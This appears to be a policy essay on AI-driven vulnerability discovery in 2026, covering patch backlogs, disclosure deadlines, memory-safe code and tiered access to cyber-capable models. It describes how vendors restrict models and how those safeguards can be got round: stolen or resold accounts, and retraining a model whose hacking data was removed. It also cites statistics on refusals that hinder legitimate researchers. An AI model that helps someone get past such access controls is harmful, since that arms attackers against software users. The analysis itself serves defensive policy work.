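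Anthropic reported in May that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 400 of them. Nobody outside these companies knows how many they have fixed. One hint is that a Palo Alto Networks release that spring contained over five times as many patches as usual.

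The open-source results are easier to follow, and the number of fixes is small:

| Programme | Reported or identified | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, open source, May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Glasswing, open source, November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | 858 | 143 | 17% |

The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Anthropic warns that its patch count covers fixes that maintainers have released, and users may not have installed them.

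VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much worse figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 new findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this figure with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the 217 are the findings marked "fixed" in the public ledger, a subset of the 629. Cornelißen also points out that the ledger leaves out whatever partners quietly repair in their own products.

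Maintainers have kept releasing fixes, contrary to the claim that fixes have stalled. Garrity's own September article gave the dashboard's total as 421, so maintainers released about 208 more patches in the following two months. That is still slow. At the same pace, they would need about three and a half years to fix the other 4,458 bugs Anthropic had reported by November. Some of those reports are mistaken, and many went out only in the autumn, so the true backlog is probably smaller.

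OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, on 11 May (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*). OpenAI's *Daybreak* promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, infrastructure operators and others, plus $17 million in credits and direct support for open source. Its open-source initiative, Patch the Planet, covers 41 projects. OpenAI and its partners wrote and tested 263 patches, and maintainers had accepted 143 of them.

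Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. By June, customers of OpenAI's scanning tool had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, according to OpenAI, though a finding can be much less serious than a vulnerability. Anthropic's similar tool helped customers patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says companies are faster largely because they can order their staff to repair their code, while an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer.

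### The load on volunteers

OpenAI estimates that 70% to 90% of modern software relies on open-source code, and small teams with little money maintain many of the most important projects. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

Anthropic can't check its findings fast enough either. It pays six outside firms to reproduce each bug and write a report, but in October it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It now lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. By November, 3,225 of its 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers had not yet replied to 1,452 of the 5,087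 reports.

VulnCheck's best criticism is that sending unchecked reports moves work from a well-funded company to volunteers. The maintainers did ask for the reports, and some would rather see a doubtful finding today than a confirmed one in three months. But when maintainers agree to a scan, they don't know how much of their free time the reports will take.

A report that comes with a tested patch is much more useful. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how engineers from the security company Trail of Bits review findings before maintainers see them. Cornelißen's small service checks every finding and sends evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen has an interest in promoting the service, and 15 projects may not be typical, but the gap between 80% and 12% is large enough to suggest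 that careful checking leads to more fixes.

Software projects need continued funding after a round of fixes, because somebody has to review new code and release updates every year. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, argues for sustained investment and asks policymakers to help in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026). It wrote the piece after several flaws were discovered in PHP, a language that many websites use.

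### Disclosure deadlines

A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker in private and publishes the details later. By convention, publication comes 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the maker finishes one sooner. The deadline pushes the maker to fix the flaw, and the delay gives users time to update.

The 90 days are fairly safe only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw. If the chance of that happening is 1% a month, it is about 3% over three months. If many people are running similar models on the same code and the chance is 15% a month, it is about 39% over three months.

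Rediscovery seems to be common. VulnCheck counts 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, or 23%, though Claude may have reported some of these bugs twice itself. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other researchers keep finding the same bugs, some attackers can probably find them too.

The 45 days after a patch protect users even less, because the patch is already public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If so, keeping the written description secret achieves little, and projects need to patch and release faster.

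Older versions make the problem worse because maintainers often fix the main copy of their code but forget a released version that people still use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. An attacker who finds one can learn about the flaw from the fix in the main copy, while users of the older version have no update to install.

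Shorter disclosure deadlines would help projects that can meet them, but if a volunteer needs 60 days to fix a flaw and the researcher publishes it after 30, attackers have a month to exploit it before it is fixed. A better rule would probably keep a long deadline for writing the fix but shorten the time between the fix and its release.

Some projects are giving up secrecy for less serious flaws, where it helps least. Cornelißen writes that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public because of an "avalanche" of reports. Attackers can read these reports too, but more people can help handle them, and the maintainers can save private handling for serious flaws.

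### Faster releases and safer code

Mozilla now ships Firefox's point releases, the small updates between major versions, roughly weekly instead of monthly. This cuts the average time a finished fix waits for release from about 15 days to three or four. The fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied had waited a median of 19 days.

Three days is still a long time if a model can write an exploit in an hour, and more frequent releases leave less time for testing. Mozilla could shorten the gap further by publishing the code for a security fix only when it releases the update, but this is awkward for a project that does most of its work in public.

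Xiao and colleagues argue that reducing the number of bugs is a more durable solution than patching them faster. They recommend moving critical code to memory-safe languages such as Rust. The server in the file-transfer example lacked a length check. In C, an older language that much of the internet still depends on, this mistake lets overlong input overwrite neighbouring memory. Ordinary Rust code checks the length automatically and stops, so an attacker can at most crash the server.

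By a rough count, 70% of the flaws with public CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors like this one. The share is probably higher than in software generally, because Anthropic's early searches focused on memory errors. The rest include some of the worst flaws on the list, such as a way to log in to the chat program Rocket.Chat as an administrator without a password. Rust wouldn't have prevented that flaw, because the mistake was in the program's logic rather than its handling of memory.

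Rewriting old software takes years and can introduce new mistakes, so it makes the most sense for the parts that handle data from untrusted sources. For the rest, makers can add protections that block a whole class of exploits without fixing the individual flaws. With a hardware shadow stack, for example, the processor keeps a second, protected copy of the address each subroutine should return to. If an attacker has changed the ordinary copy, the two no longer match and the processor stops the program. A related protection, Control Flow Guard, restricts where a Windows program can jump.

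These protections also work against undiscovered flaws, although attackers can sometimes combine several flaws to get around them. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's $35 million fund will also pay for designs that prevent whole classes of attack, which may be a better use of the money than patching bugs one at a time.

### Who gets the strongest models

AI developers can also limit who can use their models for hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted defenders abilities that ordinary customers don't get. Anthropic's programme has had three levels of access since October.

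OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models for approved defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained specially for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Applicants must prove their identity and accept monitoring, and individual users have needed a hardware security key since September. The key makes stolen accounts harder to use, which matters because attackers buy illegally resold access.

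OpenAI also measured how often its models carry out advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because OpenAI has also trained Sol itself to refuse them. A legitimate researcher without Red access therefore gets almost no help with this kind of work, and even approved researchers complained about refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber. The test covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards interfere with routine tasks like reviewing code.

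Refusals hinder security research because researchers often need an exploit to show that a flaw is serious. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, an OpenAI partner, says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. Researchers who don't qualify for access have to do without this help or use an open-weight model, as criminals do.

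In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that one private company, Anthropic, was deciding which infrastructure to protect first. Models tend to do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers. Schneier and Lie argued that medical devices and industrial control systems need specialists, most of whom were not among Glasswing's roughly 50 organisations. An attacker with the right expertise could use Mythos to find flaws that Anthropic's partners would miss.

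Anthropic has since given many more users access, which partly answers the objection. But each new account is another that criminals could steal or an employee could misuse, a risk that Schneier and Lie barely discuss.

A scanning service avoids some of this trade-off. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos 5 to scan code that a customer owns and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't give the model other instructions. Anyone can download open-source code, which makes its ownership harder to establish, so Anthropic still has to know who its customers are.

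Defenders who rely on a restricted model can also lose access to it suddenly. eWeek reports that a US directive forced Anthropic to disable its public model Fable 5 worldwide. Fable models are available again, but a company that depends on one for scanning needs a replacement ready.

### Removing attack material from training

None of these controls works on an open-weight model, so the Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less able to hack. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and exercises while trying to preserve its general programming skill.

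*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cut and 33% for its predecessor. The cut therefore removed 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Much of the skill needed for hacking seems to come from programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

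If the model consistently fails the same tasks, the removal prevents it from completing about one in ten of the tasks it could otherwise do. Earlier tests of other models suggest that failures cluster on hard targets, so this is probably closer to the truth than random failure. If failures were random, an attacker would need only about 12% more attempts for each success, which is hardly an obstacle.

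Removing the material has one advantage over refusals, which is that an attacker has to teach the model what it is missing. This takes data, computing power and some expertise, but one skilled group could do it and publish the result for everyone else. Removal also makes the model less useful to defenders, and Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models improve security by letting more organisations check their own software.

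### What the limits buy

Limits on the leading models do little to stop attacks like those in autumn 2026, since most ARTEX users had cheap Chinese models.

The limits matter more for well-protected software. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and an open-weight model was writing Firefox exploits by the end of October. If the two models were roughly equal at this task, the restriction gave defenders about six months. That helped only if they used the time. Open-source maintainers released several hundred patches from Glasswing in that period, while tens of thousands of candidate vulnerabilities were still waiting.

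The six months still helped, especially at large companies that could fix their own products. But staged access provides only a head start, so a developer that restricts a model without also paying for fixes gives up much of the benefit.

### Attackers or defenders?

Anthropic expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will use strong models to catch bugs before release, making important software much harder to attack. It also warns of a dangerous period before then, while people find flaws faster than they patch them.

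In the long run, the number of exploitable flaws in a program depends on how fast new ones appear as well as how fast developers remove them. Suppose a program gains two exploitable flaws a month and its developers remove 10% of the existing ones each month. The number settles at 20, where removals equal additions. If AI doubles the removal rate, the number settles at 10. If developers also catch half of the new flaws before release, it settles at 5. But if AI also lets developers write so much more code that ten new flaws a month get through, the program ends up with 50, even at the doubled removal rate.

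Better models will also keep finding flaws that earlier models missed, so software that seems clean now may need more fixes later. Anthropic's forecast is plausible for well-funded software that updates automatically, but much less so for abandoned programs and old devices, which may never get a fix.

David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. As Martin reports, he argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success when the exploit works or the malware "calls home". Defenders often get no such signal, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder. They also act on systems in use, so someone has to weigh each action and answer for the consequences.

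This argument applies less to writing fixes than to running a network, because before releasing a fix, a developer can check that the exploit no longer works and that the program still passes its tests. AI should therefore help defenders sooner with repairing code than with protecting live systems. Installing the repairs will still be slow because it can disrupt a business.

Anthropic and Chismon disagree mostly about emphasis, since both expect attackers to have an advantage for a while. Neither says when it will end. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon says making autonomous defence safe enough to use is still an unsolved problem.
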